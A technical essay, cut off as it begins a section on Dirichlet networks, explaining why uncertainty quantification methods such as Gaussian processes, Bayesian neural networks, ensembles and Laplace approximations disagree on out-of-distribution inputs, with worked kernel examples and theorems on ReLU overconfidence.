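# Why uncertainty methods disagree on out-of-distribution inputs

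## What uncertainty methods compute and how they can disagree

Uncertainty quantification in machine learning means measuring how far to trust a model's prediction. A hospital might use the measure to decide which scans a doctor should look at again, and a laboratory might use it to choose the next experiment. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing it. These methods often roughly agree on inputs that resemble the training data, but on other inputs one method can assign very low uncertainty to a prediction while another assigns very high uncertainty to it.

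A classifier trained only on handwritten digits has ten outputs, one for each digit, and their probabilities must add up to one. If it is given the letter B, it still has to divide all the probability among the ten digits. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the same problem with a zip-code reader that is shown a bug splattered across the page and has no way to express "none of the above". Its developers can't simply add that option, because they rarely have data that represent everything a digit is not. Two methods that are equally accurate on real digits could therefore give different probabilities for the B. One might assign 10% to every digit, while another might assign 80% to 8, most of the rest to 3 and almost nothing to 2.

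The letter B example comes from Charlie Steiner's *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, a survey for people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Steiner discussed an experiment in which one kind of network, trained on digits, was far less certain about letters than the other kinds, and he wondered whether that much uncertainty was correct. A B looks like an 8, or possibly a 13 squashed together, but not like a 2, and assigning equal probability to all ten digits ignores these differences. He hoped that the methods differed because they made different background assumptions, and that people who understood those assumptions could "flexibly use different assumptions when appropriate".

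Part of this conjecture is nearly true by definition. Training data alone cannot determine what a classifier should return for an input unlike any in the training set, so something else in the method must, and that can be called a built-in assumption. The substantive questions are which part of the method is responsible in a given case, whether anyone can identify it, and whether changing it changes the uncertainty in the way the user wanted. The conjecture could also fail, because two runs of the same method can differ due to their random seeds, and numerical error can make a program depart from its stated assumptions.

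### The vocabulary

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is improbable under the distribution that produced the training data, or outside its range altogether. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) counts both new scenarios and new classes as OOD, but they pose different problems. A self-driving car trained in San Francisco that meets snow in Boston still has a correct way to steer. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. When a digit classifier is given the letter B, which belongs to a new class, none of its ten possible answers is correct.

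Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, as in a coin toss, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data could reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that this division is a modelling convention and not a property of the data, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the features and the class of models. For example, a model that receives only the image cannot resolve a smudged postcode digit, but one that also receives the name of the town might.

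Bayesian methods handle epistemic uncertainty with a prior over functions, the probability a method gives to each possible input-output function before any data arrive. Bayes's rule then raises the probability of functions that fit the training data and lowers that of functions that do not. The result is the posterior, and a prediction is an average over it. If w stands for the weights of a network and D for the training data, the probability of outcome y at input x is

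p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

An ordinary classifier returns one list of class probabilities. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) write in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that such a model captures aleatoric uncertainty but represents the probabilities themselves as fully certain. A posterior instead yields a distribution over possible lists, called a second-order distribution, whose spread represents epistemic uncertainty.

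### What the prior does where data are thin

A case with one unknown number shows how much the prior can matter. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, consider a process that produces class 1 with unknown long-run frequency ν. They give ν a Beta prior, which in its symmetric form has a density proportional to ν^(a−1)(1−ν)^(a−1). With a = 1 the prior is flat. A larger a concentrates it around one half, and a smaller a pushes it towards the extremes 0 and 1. After N observations, s of them in class 1, the predicted probability that the next case belongs to class 1 is

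(s + a) / (N + 2a).

With no data, the predicted probability of class 1 is 1/2 for every positive a. After one observation of class 1, Bayes's rule gives (1 + a)/(1 + 2a), so correct applications of the rule to the same observation give different answers depending on the prior. The probability is 2/3 with the flat prior (a = 1), about 52% with a = 10, and about 92% with a = 0.1. As a goes to 0, the probability tends to 1 and the posterior variance tends to 0, so in the limit, called the Haldane prior, one observation produces complete confidence.

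After 700 cases of class 1 in 1,000, the flat prior gives 69.96% and the Haldane prior 70%. No realistic test on well-covered inputs would tell the two apart. Grefsrud and colleagues also consider calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. They conclude that the estimate is unbiased, meaning it matches the long-run frequency on average over possible datasets, only when a = 0. That is the Haldane prior, which jumps to certainty after one observation. So no value of a gives both unbiased frequencies everywhere and estimates that return to one half where data run out.

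The Beta calculation considers only one input. A classifier has to handle many inputs, most of which it will never see in training, so it also needs an assumption about how much an observation at one input reveals about the outcome at another. This assumption determines, for example, whether a thousand 8s count as evidence about a B.

### What each method computes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a prior over functions that makes this assumption explicit. Its kernel is a function that gives the assumed correlation between the outputs at any two inputs. With the most common kernels, this correlation decreases as the inputs get farther apart. The posterior can be computed exactly with matrix algebra in regression but has to be approximated in classification.

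A Bayesian neural network (BNN) puts a probability distribution over its weights instead of using one fixed setting. The exact posterior can be computed only for the simplest networks, so practitioners sample from it or approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates trajectories through weight space that, in the long run, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. This represents the posterior faithfully but takes a lot of computation. Variational inference (VI) fits a simple distribution to the posterior, often a separate bell curve for each weight, and takes much less computation.

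Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in a network to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also switches off random units at prediction time. It runs the same input through the network many times and uses the spread of the outputs as its measure of uncertainty. It can be derived as a form of variational inference with an unusual approximating distribution.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, that start from different random weights. It averages their predictions and uses their disagreement as its measure of epistemic uncertainty. The networks are not guaranteed to disagree on an unfamiliar input, and Rudner and Toner point out that all of them may make the same mistake. Disagreement also doesn't measure randomness in the outcome. Steiner gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. Every network learns to predict heads,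 so they agree perfectly even though the toss is almost entirely random. Networks that output probabilities avoid this problem.

Dirichlet networks produce a second-order distribution in a single pass. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018), the network outputs a non-negative amount of "evidence" for each of K classes. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the Beta distribution to more than two classes. The uncertainty is K divided by the sum of those parameters. With ten digits and no evidence, the sum is 10, the uncertainty is 1 and every list of probabilities is equally likely. With 40 units of evidence for one digit and none for the others, the sum is 50, the uncertainty falls to 0.2 and that digit gets an expected probability of 41/50. Prior networks also output a Dirichlet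 distribution, but their training data includes OOD examples.

Distance-based detectors measure how far a new input lies from the training data in a network's internal feature space. Gillis and Trappenberg describe one that uses the distance to the centre of each class and another that fits a probability density to the features and treats low density as epistemic uncertainty. Both need only one pass through one network.

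Conformal prediction can be applied on top of any of these methods. It scores how badly the model's output fits each true label in a held-out calibration set, then finds a cut-off that, for a 90% target, about 90% of the scores stay below. For a new input, it returns every label whose score is below the cut-off, or an interval for regression. It guarantees that coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted sets or intervals, will be at least 90% on average. But the proof requires calibration cases and new cases to be interchangeable, and OOD inputs break this condition. The predicted set for the letter B can never include the true label, because it contains only digits.

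### Disagreement in size, in ranking and in results

Grefsrud and colleagues ran six methods on the same two artificial datasets and found that the size of the uncertainty differed between methods far from the training data. The inputs were points in a plane, in two overlapping classes, generated from a chosen formula so that the true class frequencies were known. Four methods used neural networks (an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, an evidential Dirichlet network and Monte Carlo dropout). The other two were a GP and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates the density of the data. Within a radius of 20 or 30, where training points were plentiful, all six matched the true frequencies fairly well. At radii of 700 to 1,000, the GP gave class 1 a probability of about 0.5 with high uncertainty. The networks gave it a probability of about 1 with uncertainty near zero in almost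 every case, though the evidential network was noisier on one of the datasets, at around 0.9.

The networks' estimates can be more accurate than the GP's. In the tail of one dataset, where training points were already scarce, the networks' estimates nearly matched the true frequencies, while the GP's were underconfident. The networks' way of extrapolating happened to suit that dataset.

Methods can also make the same prediction with different uncertainty. In another test, the two classes were statistically identical, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the evidential network under some settings predicted 0.5 with an uncertainty close to zero, as if the probability were known almost exactly. The mixture model also predicted 0.5, but with an uncertainty of about 0.29, the value its flat prior implies in the absence of data.

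Many applications need only the order of inputs by uncertainty, not its size, to decide which inputs to send to a person first or which to reject. They compute a single number from the model's output, the uncertainty score, and sort the inputs by it. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random OOD input as more uncertain than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. If two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.2 and two OOD inputs score 0.15 and 0.3, the OOD input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Tripling every score would not change the AUROC, because the order stays the same. Two methods can therefore give scores of very different sizes and still rank every input the same way. Two methods with the same AUROC of 75% can also differ completely in which inputs they misrank.

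Benchmark rankings depend on the test as well as on the methods. Coverage depends on the width of a method's intervals, while AUROC does not depend on the size of its uncertainty values, so a method can lead on coverage and trail on AUROC. Gillis and Trappenberg, who grade some twenty methods from low to high, caution that the underlying studies differ in architecture, dataset and type of shift, and that rankings change with the dataset and the shift. Hofman and colleagues varied the uncertainty score and found that the best one depended on the task. Mutual information, which measures disagreement among models, did best at detecting OOD inputs. For choosing which examples to label next, a score that registers only disagreement about the most likely class did better. For deciding when to abstain, the best score was derived from the loss the user would apply to the predictions.

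### Where the assumptions enter

Such conflicts can originate at five points in a method.

1. The prior and the architecture together determine which functions are probable before training. A bell-curve prior over weights means one thing in a network built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) and another in a network with smooth, bounded units.
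2. The approximation replaces the posterior with something cheaper. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the common forms of VI and Monte Carlo dropout concentrate around a single solution, although very different settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, and so understate epistemic uncertainty.
3. The training objective can reward uncertainty directly. Sensoy and colleagues add a term to the loss that penalises evidence for wrong classes and pulls the output towards the uniform Dirichlet, their "I do not know" state, and they raise its weight gradually over the first ten passes through the data. For prior networks the choice of OOD training examples does similar work.
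4. The learned features decide what counts as far away. If a digit classifier keeps track of closed loops and little else, a B will land among the 8s, and a detector that measures distance in that space has nothing to detect.
5. The score compresses the output into one number. Let one member of a two-network ensemble be certain of 8 and the other certain of 3. In a second ensemble, let both members give 50% to each. The averages are identical and so is their entropy, one bit. Mutual information, which subtracts the members' own average entropy, is one bit in the first ensemble and zero in the second.

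These are hard to tell apart from a method's outputs alone, as the experiment of Grefsrud and colleagues illustrates. They offer several explanations for the networks' extreme probabilities. One is that the networks behave as if they had the Haldane prior, though the authors warn against reading too much into that. Another is that the approximations may be the cause. ReLU networks may also extrapolate this way because, far enough from the data, they become linear functions of the input, which the final normalising step turns into probabilities near 0 or 1. Switching to bounded units raised the uncertainty only sometimes. Their mixture model has an explicit flat prior and should return 0.5 where there are no data, but on the two main datasets its estimates drifted towards 1 as the training set grew. The authors suspect numerical error.

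Different kinds of evidence help rule out different explanations for why uncertainty methods disagree. A theorem can establish how a given prior and architecture must behave far from the data, without experimental noise, but an out-of-distribution input can also be close to the data, as a letter B is to the digit 8. In small experiments, researchers can compute a near-exact posterior as a reference, so any remaining gap between it and a less compute-intensive method with the same prior is due to the approximation. Running HMC on image classifiers extends this comparison to realistic networks, but few researchers have enough compute to do it. A counterexample can show that two scores computed from the same model output rank the same inputs differently, but not how often this happens.

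Benchmarks supply the frequencies, but two entries on a leaderboard usually differ in several of the five respects at once, so a gap between them can't be attributed to any one difference. The most direct test of Steiner's conjecture is to change one assumption, keep the rest of the method the same, and predict how the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs will change. If the prediction fails, or comes true only when performance on ordinary digits gets worse, then the assumption was not as free a choice as he hoped.

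## Mathematical results on behaviour far from the training data

The effect of a single assumption is easiest to isolate in Gaussian processes, because their posterior in regression has an exact formula. If two GPs have the same data and noise level but give different uncertainty, the difference must come from the prior, specifically the kernel.

### The posterior variance of a Gaussian process

Take a GP with prior mean zero and kernel k, and one training observation y at the input x₁, equal to the function's value there plus noise of variance s². Before anyone sees y, the function's value f(x) at a new input x has variance k(x, x), y has variance k(x₁, x₁) + s², and the covariance between them is k(x, x₁). Since they are jointly Gaussian, f(x) splits into a multiple of y and a remainder r that is independent of y:

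f(x) = b·y + r, where b = k(x, x₁) / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²).

Observing y turns b·y into a known number, so only r remains uncertain. Variances of independent parts add up, so the variance of r is the variance of f(x) minus the variance of b·y:

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²).

This is the prior variance minus the part that the observation explains. That part is large when the kernel ties x closely to x₁, and zero when it treats them as unrelated. With n observations the same step gives

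v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x),

where k(x) lists the covariances between x and the training inputs, K holds the covariances among the training inputs and I is the identity matrix.

Neither formula contains y. For a fixed kernel and noise level, a GP's uncertainty depends on where the observations lie and not on what they turned out to be. A surprising outcome moves the prediction but leaves the variance as it was. (In practice people often tune the kernel's settings to the outcomes, which lets the outcomes in indirectly.)

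### One observation, three kernels

Put the single observation at x = 1, with noise variance 0.01, and compare three kernels:

- The linear kernel, xx', describes straight lines through the origin with an unknown slope.
- The radial (RBF) kernel, exp(−(x − x')²/2), describes smooth functions whose values at distant inputs are almost unrelated. Its length-scale and prior variance are both 1.
- The periodic kernel, exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x')/2)), describes functions that repeat every 2 units.

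At x = 3, the linear kernel has prior variance 9 and covariance 3 with the observation, so the posterior variance is 9 − 9/1.01 = 0.089. The RBF kernel has prior variance 1 and covariance e⁻² = 0.135, so the posterior variance is 1 − 0.018/1.01 = 0.98. Under the periodic kernel, x = 3 is exactly one period from the observation, so the covariance is 1 and the posterior variance is 1 − 1/1.01 = 0.0099. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

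| Posterior variance at | Linear | RBF | Periodic |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| x = 2 | 0.040 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| x = 3 | 0.089 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| x = 31 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 0.0099 |

The three models make identical predictions at the observed point. Before the observation, they also gave y the same normal distribution, with variance 1.01, so the observation is not evidence for one kernel over another. They disagree everywhere else in the table, and which model is most uncertain depends on x. The variance is largest under the periodic kernel at x = 2, the RBF kernel at x = 3 and the linear kernel at x = 31. The linear kernel's variance overtakes the RBF kernel's just past x = 10. At x = 0, where there are no data, the linear kernel gives zero variance because every line in its prior passes through the origin.

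The kernels also rank inputs differently by uncertainty. The linear kernel gives far higher uncertainty at x = 31 than at x = 2, and the periodic kernel does the reverse. A user who sends the most uncertain inputs to a human reviewer would therefore send different ones depending on the kernel. These differences arise under exact inference, so they don't come from a poor approximation or a bug.

### When the variance resembles a density estimate

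With the RBF kernel, k(x, x) is the same everywhere. The posterior variance is then a constant minus a term that is large near the training inputs and disappears away from them. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, write it as

v(x) = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ),

where the weights βᵢ(x) depend on the new input and the training set. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every training input and adds up the bumps to estimate how common inputs are in each region. They therefore describe the variance, loosely, as a constant minus p(x), the density of the training inputs. This would give a principled reason to use it for OOD detection, since low density is nearly the definition of an OOD input.

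The GP's variance resembles a density estimate only roughly. Suppose a training set has one observation at one input and 1,000 at another far away. A density estimate would be 1,000 times higher at the second input. The GP's variance after n observations at the same input is s²/(n + s²), which is 0.0099 for one observation and 0.00001 for 1,000. Both are practically zero compared with a prior variance of 1. So the variance mostly depends on whether there are any data within about a length-scale, and hardly separates rare inputs from common ones. D'Angelo and Henning add that density estimates of this kind probably get much worse as the number of input dimensions grows, and images have hundreds or thousands.

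### Infinitely wide networks

A very wide neural network also has a kernel. If the weights of a network with one hidden layer are drawn independently at random with mean zero, and the variance of the output weights is inversely proportional to the layer's width, each output is a sum of many small independent contributions. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution as the width grows, so the limiting random function is a GP. D'Angelo and Henning credit the one-hidden-layer result to Neal in 1996 and the extension to deeper networks to two groups in 2018.

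For regression with Gaussian noise, this correspondence gives the exact posterior of an infinitely wide BNN without sampling. It holds only for priors of this form, in which the variance of the weights shrinks as the width grows.

The activation function determines the kernel. For one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, the kernel is proportional to

‖x‖ ‖x'‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and θ is the angle between x and x'. Setting x' = x shows that the prior variance grows with the square of the distance from the origin. The density reading needs a constant prior variance and a covariance that falls with the distance between two inputs, and this kernel has neither property. D'Angelo and Henning reached the same conclusion for deeper networks, partly by plotting the covariances, and they see no principled reason to expect good OOD detection from such a kernel.

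In one dimension, two positive inputs have an angle of zero between them, so the ReLU kernel is proportional to xx', the linear kernel. A positive and a negative input have an angle of π between them, so their covariance is zero. The kernel here is scaled to give a prior variance of 1 at x = 1. After an observation at that point, the infinitely wide network has variance 0.089 at x = 3 and 1 at x = −1, although both inputs are 2 units from the observation.

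Other activation functions give other priors, so choosing a neural network doesn't by itself determine how uncertainty behaves far from the training data. Cosine units give a kernel very close to the RBF kernel. Radial units, each active only near its own centre, give a prior variance that decreases with distance from the origin if the centres are drawn from a Gaussian around it. Without an output bias, every function in that prior tends to zero far from the origin, so the epistemic uncertainty vanishes there, even though a user might want it to be high. D'Angelo and Henning also sampled finite networks with HMC on small problems, and these behaved much like their infinite-width counterparts.

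### Ruling out one of two functions

The exact Bayesian posterior is not guaranteed to do well on OOD benchmarks, although many papers test new Bayesian approximations on them as if it were. D'Angelo and Henning give a short argument for this, which appeared earlier in the workshop paper *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021). Suppose the prior allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input, and g generated the data. Once the data rule out h, only g is left, so epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere, including at inputs far outside the training range.

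The argument also works with noisy data, under one extra condition. Let q be the posterior probability of h. The variance of the function's value at x is

q(1 − q)(g(x) − h(x))².

If h is always g + 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and the functions start out equally probable, a single observation that falls exactly on g reduces q to about 2 × 10⁻²². The variance is then also about 2 × 10⁻²² at every x. But if the gap between g and h grows without limit, so does the variance, however small q is, unless it is zero. The linear kernel behaves this way. The observation at x = 1 determines the slope almost completely, but the small remaining uncertainty still produces a variance of 9.5 at x = 31.

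A model can be uncertain about an unfamiliar input only if its prior puts real probability on functions that agree on the training data but disagree at that input. Allowing many more than two functions doesn't guarantee this, so a neural network's ability to approximate almost any function isn't enough. The periodic kernel allows infinitely many functions, yet one observation at x = 1 still determines the value at x = 3.

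D'Angelo and Henning see a conflict between OOD detection and accuracy. Prior knowledge improves predictions by making most functions improbable, which leaves fewer plausible functions that could differ on OOD inputs. In their test on periodic data, the periodic kernel predicted better than the RBF kernel but was useless for detecting inputs outside the training range. If the process is truly periodic, low uncertainty outside that range is correct, even though it fails to flag those inputs as unfamiliar. Someone therefore has to decide whether the uncertainty should measure how reliable a prediction is or how unfamiliar its input is.

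### Why ReLU classifiers become certain

Users often treat an ordinary classifier's highest class probability as its confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for ReLU classifiers this confidence tends to 1 as the input moves away from the origin along almost any ray.

Each ReLU unit is linear on either side of its threshold. Together the units cut the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides, and within each region the whole network is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Now multiply an input x by a growing factor t. A straight line that leaves a convex region never returns to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so at some point the ray must enter a region and stay there. In that last region the logit of class k,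 its score before conversion to a probability, is

f_k(tx) = t (v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The gap between the leading class and any other grows in proportion to t. The softmax function, which converts logits to probabilities, takes exponentials, so the leading class soon gets almost everything. With two classes and a gap of 0.5t, its probability is 62% at t = 1, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20.

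The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear part v_k in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network could hardly violate. The phrase "almost every ray" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the lead. The result covers convolutional and residual networks, pooling and leaky ReLU units, but it requires an unbounded input space.

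Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant chosen on held-out data, doesn't help because the gap still goes to infinity, only more slowly. The proof also doesn't depend on which class is correct, so a network that happens to extrapolate well is certain for the same reason as one that extrapolates badly.

The proof also helps explain why bounded units only sometimes raised the uncertainty in the experiment of Grefsrud and colleagues. Bounded units level off along a ray, so the logits approach constants and the confidence approaches a limit below 100%, though that limit could still be 99.99%.

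Hein and colleagues proved the opposite behaviour for a network of radial units, with one centred on each training input. Its logits are sums of terms proportional to exp(−γ × squared distance), where γ sets how quickly a unit's output falls off. Far from every training input all the terms vanish, the logits become equal and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. This theorem also gives a distance. Every probability lies within ε of 1/K if the squared distance to the nearest training input is at least

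(1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between the coefficients of any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.2 is enough.

With this architecture, two uncertainty scores can also conflict far from the data. If every network in an ensemble consisted of radial units without output biases, each would give every class probability 1/K there. The entropy of their average prediction would then be as high as possible, while their disagreement would be zero.

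### What a distribution over the weights changes

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights can keep the limiting confidence below 1, even if only the last layer's weights have one. Their main method, the Laplace approximation, centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and takes its covariance from the curvature of the log posterior there, so it works on an already trained network.

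With two classes and only the last layer uncertain, the logit is wᵀφ, where φ contains the features that the rest of the network computes. If the weights w have mean μ and covariance Σ, the logit has mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ. A standard approximation, known as the probit approximation, gives the averaged probability as σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and

z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Along a ray the features eventually grow in proportion to t. The numerator then grows like t, and so does the square root of the variance, so t cancels and z approaches a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limiting confidence is at most

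σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ)),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction in which the data and prior determine the weights best.

Far from the data, nearly every draw of the weights gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so the average is the share of draws that favour the class. Suppose a single feature grows along the ray and its weight has mean 2. With a standard deviation of 1, about 97.7% of draws are positive, so the averaged probability tends to 97.7%. The probit approximation gives a limit of 96.0% instead. With a standard deviation of 10 the exact limit is 57.9%, and with 0.1 it is indistinguishable from 100%.

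The theorem gives a bound below 1 for each network, but no such bound holds for all networks, so the limiting confidence can be arbitrarily close to 1. This limit moves back towards 1 as the weights become better determined, which usually happens with more training data. The theorem also assumes two classes, a Gaussian over the weights with some variance in every direction, and the probit approximation. The version for all layers also requires approximating the network as a linear function of its weights around their mean.

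The user controls much of the limit through the prior variance of the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that under the Laplace approximation, confidence falls as this variance rises and returns to that of the ordinary network as the variance goes to zero. A higher variance also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, so they chose a value that balanced high confidence on correct validation labels against low confidence on images of random noise. For a network trained on two hard-to-separate digits, the approximation lowered mean confidence from 100% to 67.5% on noise images scaled up 100 times and from 99.9% to 79.4% on ordinary test digits, although it does not move the boundary between the two classes.

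For more than two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues had experiments but no theorem. They tested networks on noise images scaled up by a factor of 2,000. The last-layer method cut mean confidence on the noise from 98.7% to 17.4% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For a network trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, it cut confidence only from 100% to 99.9%. The AUROC was 9.6%, meaning the network was nearly always more confident on noise than on real digits. Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods do well in this regime, but the MNIST result is a clear exception. A richer Gaussian over all the layers reduced the MNIST network's mean confidence on the noise to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 97.3%.

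### Making the limit uniform

The confidence stays too high because the logit's mean grows like t while its variance grows only like t². A variance that grew faster would outweigh the growth in the mean and lower the confidence. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) achieve this faster growth by adding infinitely many ReLU features to the trained network.

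In one dimension, the construction places ReLU units at regular intervals along the positive axis and gives their output weights independent random values. A unit with threshold c outputs x − c once x passes c, so it contributes variance proportional to (x − c)². As the units become infinitely dense and the variance of each weight shrinks to match, the total variance becomes proportional to the integral of (x − c)² from c = 0 to c = x, which is x³/3. A mirror image covers the negative axis. For inputs with several dimensions, the construction averages the kernels of the individual dimensions.

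Adding a GP with this kernel to each logit leaves the mean unchanged, so z behaves like t/√t³ = 1/√t and tends to zero. For C classes, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that every class probability tends to 1/C along every ray. The proof again assumes a Gaussian over the weights, a linear approximation to the network and an extension of the probit approximation to several classes. Their experiments instead averaged over random draws, and confidence reached 1/C on all four image datasets they tried.

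This result depends on where the ReLU units' thresholds lie, not only on having infinitely many units. The network in the earlier correspondence is also infinitely wide, but its prior variance grows only with the square of the distance because its random weights and biases place most thresholds near the origin. The new construction spreads the thresholds evenly all the way out. Both are reasonable definitions of an infinite ReLU network, but they behave differently far from the training data because their priors differ.

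### Ensembles, dropout and trees

Ulmer and Cinà, in *Know Your Limits*, extend the ray argument to deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and other methods that average several ReLU classifiers. They let one input feature grow while holding the others fixed, as might happen if someone enters a blood test result in the wrong unit. They prove that four common scores converge to fixed values: the highest averaged class probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction and the approximate mutual information. Their theorem requires every feature to have some effect on every logit in the region of each network where the input ends up. For a single network's confidence to approach 1, the growing feature must also affect no two logits equally.

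When every network in an ensemble becomes certain of one class far from the training data, the ensemble's entropy and mutual information settle at values that depend only on how many networks choose each class. Five networks and two classes can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives the averaged prediction an entropy of 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. The mutual information is the same because each network's own entropy has gone to zero. The ensemble's uncertainty therefore depends on whether its few training runs happened to produce networks that extrapolate to the same class.

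Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods can't detect OOD inputs reliably, because they assign the same level of certainty across vast areas. Their theorem alone doesn't establish this, because a score can converge to a high value. For example, a 3–2 split between networks gives nearly the highest entropy that two classes allow. A classifier that gave every class probability 1/C far from the training data would also have a constant score there, yet it would detect those inputs very well. Detection fails if the constant is as low as the score on familiar data, and whether it is depends on how the networks differ.

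Their plots on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons illustrate this. Several methods had large open areas of constant uncertainty, though these were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. With mutual information as the score, uncertainty was lowest around the training data, as one would want. The theorem's condition can fail, notably where a decision boundary runs parallel to the growing feature. For one of their classifiers, it failed at about 6.3% of the plotted points. They leave open whether the theorem extends to GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. It doesn't apply to categorical features, which can't grow.

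In regression, unlike classification, an ensemble of ReLU networks has no softmax to level off its outputs, so each network's output continues along its own straight line. Unless the slopes are equal, the disagreement between networks grows in proportion to t, as the standard deviation does under the linear kernel.

An ordinary decision tree sorts inputs into groups by thresholds on single features, and it predicts the average outcome, or the class frequencies, of the training cases in the same group. Once a feature has passed its last threshold, increasing it further can't change the group, so the prediction stays exactly constant. The disagreement between the trees of a random forest is then constant too. This result requires both single-feature thresholds and a constant prediction in each group.

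Suppose the true relation is y = 2x and the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, without noise. Each tree in a large forest is trained on ten cases drawn at random with replacement, and splits until every distinct case has its own group. About 65% of the trees will have x = 10 in their sample, and they predict 20 for any larger input. Most of the others predict 18. The standard deviation across trees is about 1.6 at x = 11, where the true value is 22, and still about 1.6 at x = 31, where the true value is 62. Networks that had learned the line would predict 62 at x = 31 and might agree closely. If y instead levelled off after x = 10, the forest's predictions would be nearly right, and the networks' predictions would be wrong even if they agreed closely.

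### Unfamiliar inputs that are close to the data

Except for the result for radial units, these theorems show that a behaviour occurs beyond some distance without giving that distance. Images raise a further problem because their pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so those values can't be scaled up indefinitely.

Hein and colleagues scaled up images of uniform noise until trained networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). When they cut the scaled values back to the permitted range, the network's confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images on every dataset. So overconfidence also occurs inside the range of valid images, though these images are odd. For example, if pixel values are uniform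 between 0 and 1, multiplying them by 28.1 and cutting them off at 1 sets about 96% of them to the maximum.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the same digit classifiers on two kinds of unfamiliar input: handwritten letters and noise at 2,000 times its normal brightness. Adding the richer Gaussian over all layers raised the AUROC for the scaled noise from 0.1% to 97.3%, but for letters only from 89.2% to 89.6%. Mean confidence fell on letters, from 82.3% to 58.7%, but it also fell on ordinary digits, from 99.2% to 92.9%. The last-layer method, which had failed on scaled noise, ranked letters better than the all-layer method, with an AUROC of 92.0%. Good behaviour in the limit therefore doesn't imply good behaviour on letters, or the reverse.

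Hein and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained networks to give equal probability to all classes on noise images and on slightly altered versions of those images, chosen to make the network as confident as possible. For the digit classifier, mean confidence fell from 65.4% to 23.9% on photographs of clothing, but only from 82.1% to 75.2% on letters. The trained networks were still ReLU networks, so the limit still applied. Training this way raised the median scaling factor for MNIST to 3 × 10¹⁵, which no real input will reach, but on CIFAR-100 the factor stayed at 9.9.

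The infinite-feature extension has the same weakness near the training data, where its added variance is almost zero by design and so barely affects uncertainty. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also applied the extra GP to the hidden layers, where an input close to the training data in pixel space may lie far from it. They measured the share of OOD images a detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones. For digits, this fell from 24.8% to 3.9%, averaged over five OOD datasets. For CIFAR-10, it fell only from 29.8% to 29.6% when they tuned the size of the added variance on ordinary validation images. Tuning it on noise images as well lowered the figure to 24.2% but made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. They attribute this to each layer's kernel having a single scale parameter, which can't give outliers a high variance while keeping it low for nearby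 training images.

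## Theory and tests of networks trained to report their own uncertainty

Kristiadi and colleagues' corrections add uncertainty to a network after training. A Dirichlet network instead learns to estimate its uncertainty during training and outputs the estimate alongside its class probabilities. Any assumptions built into it about unfamiliar inputs must come from its loss, its training examples or the form of its output.

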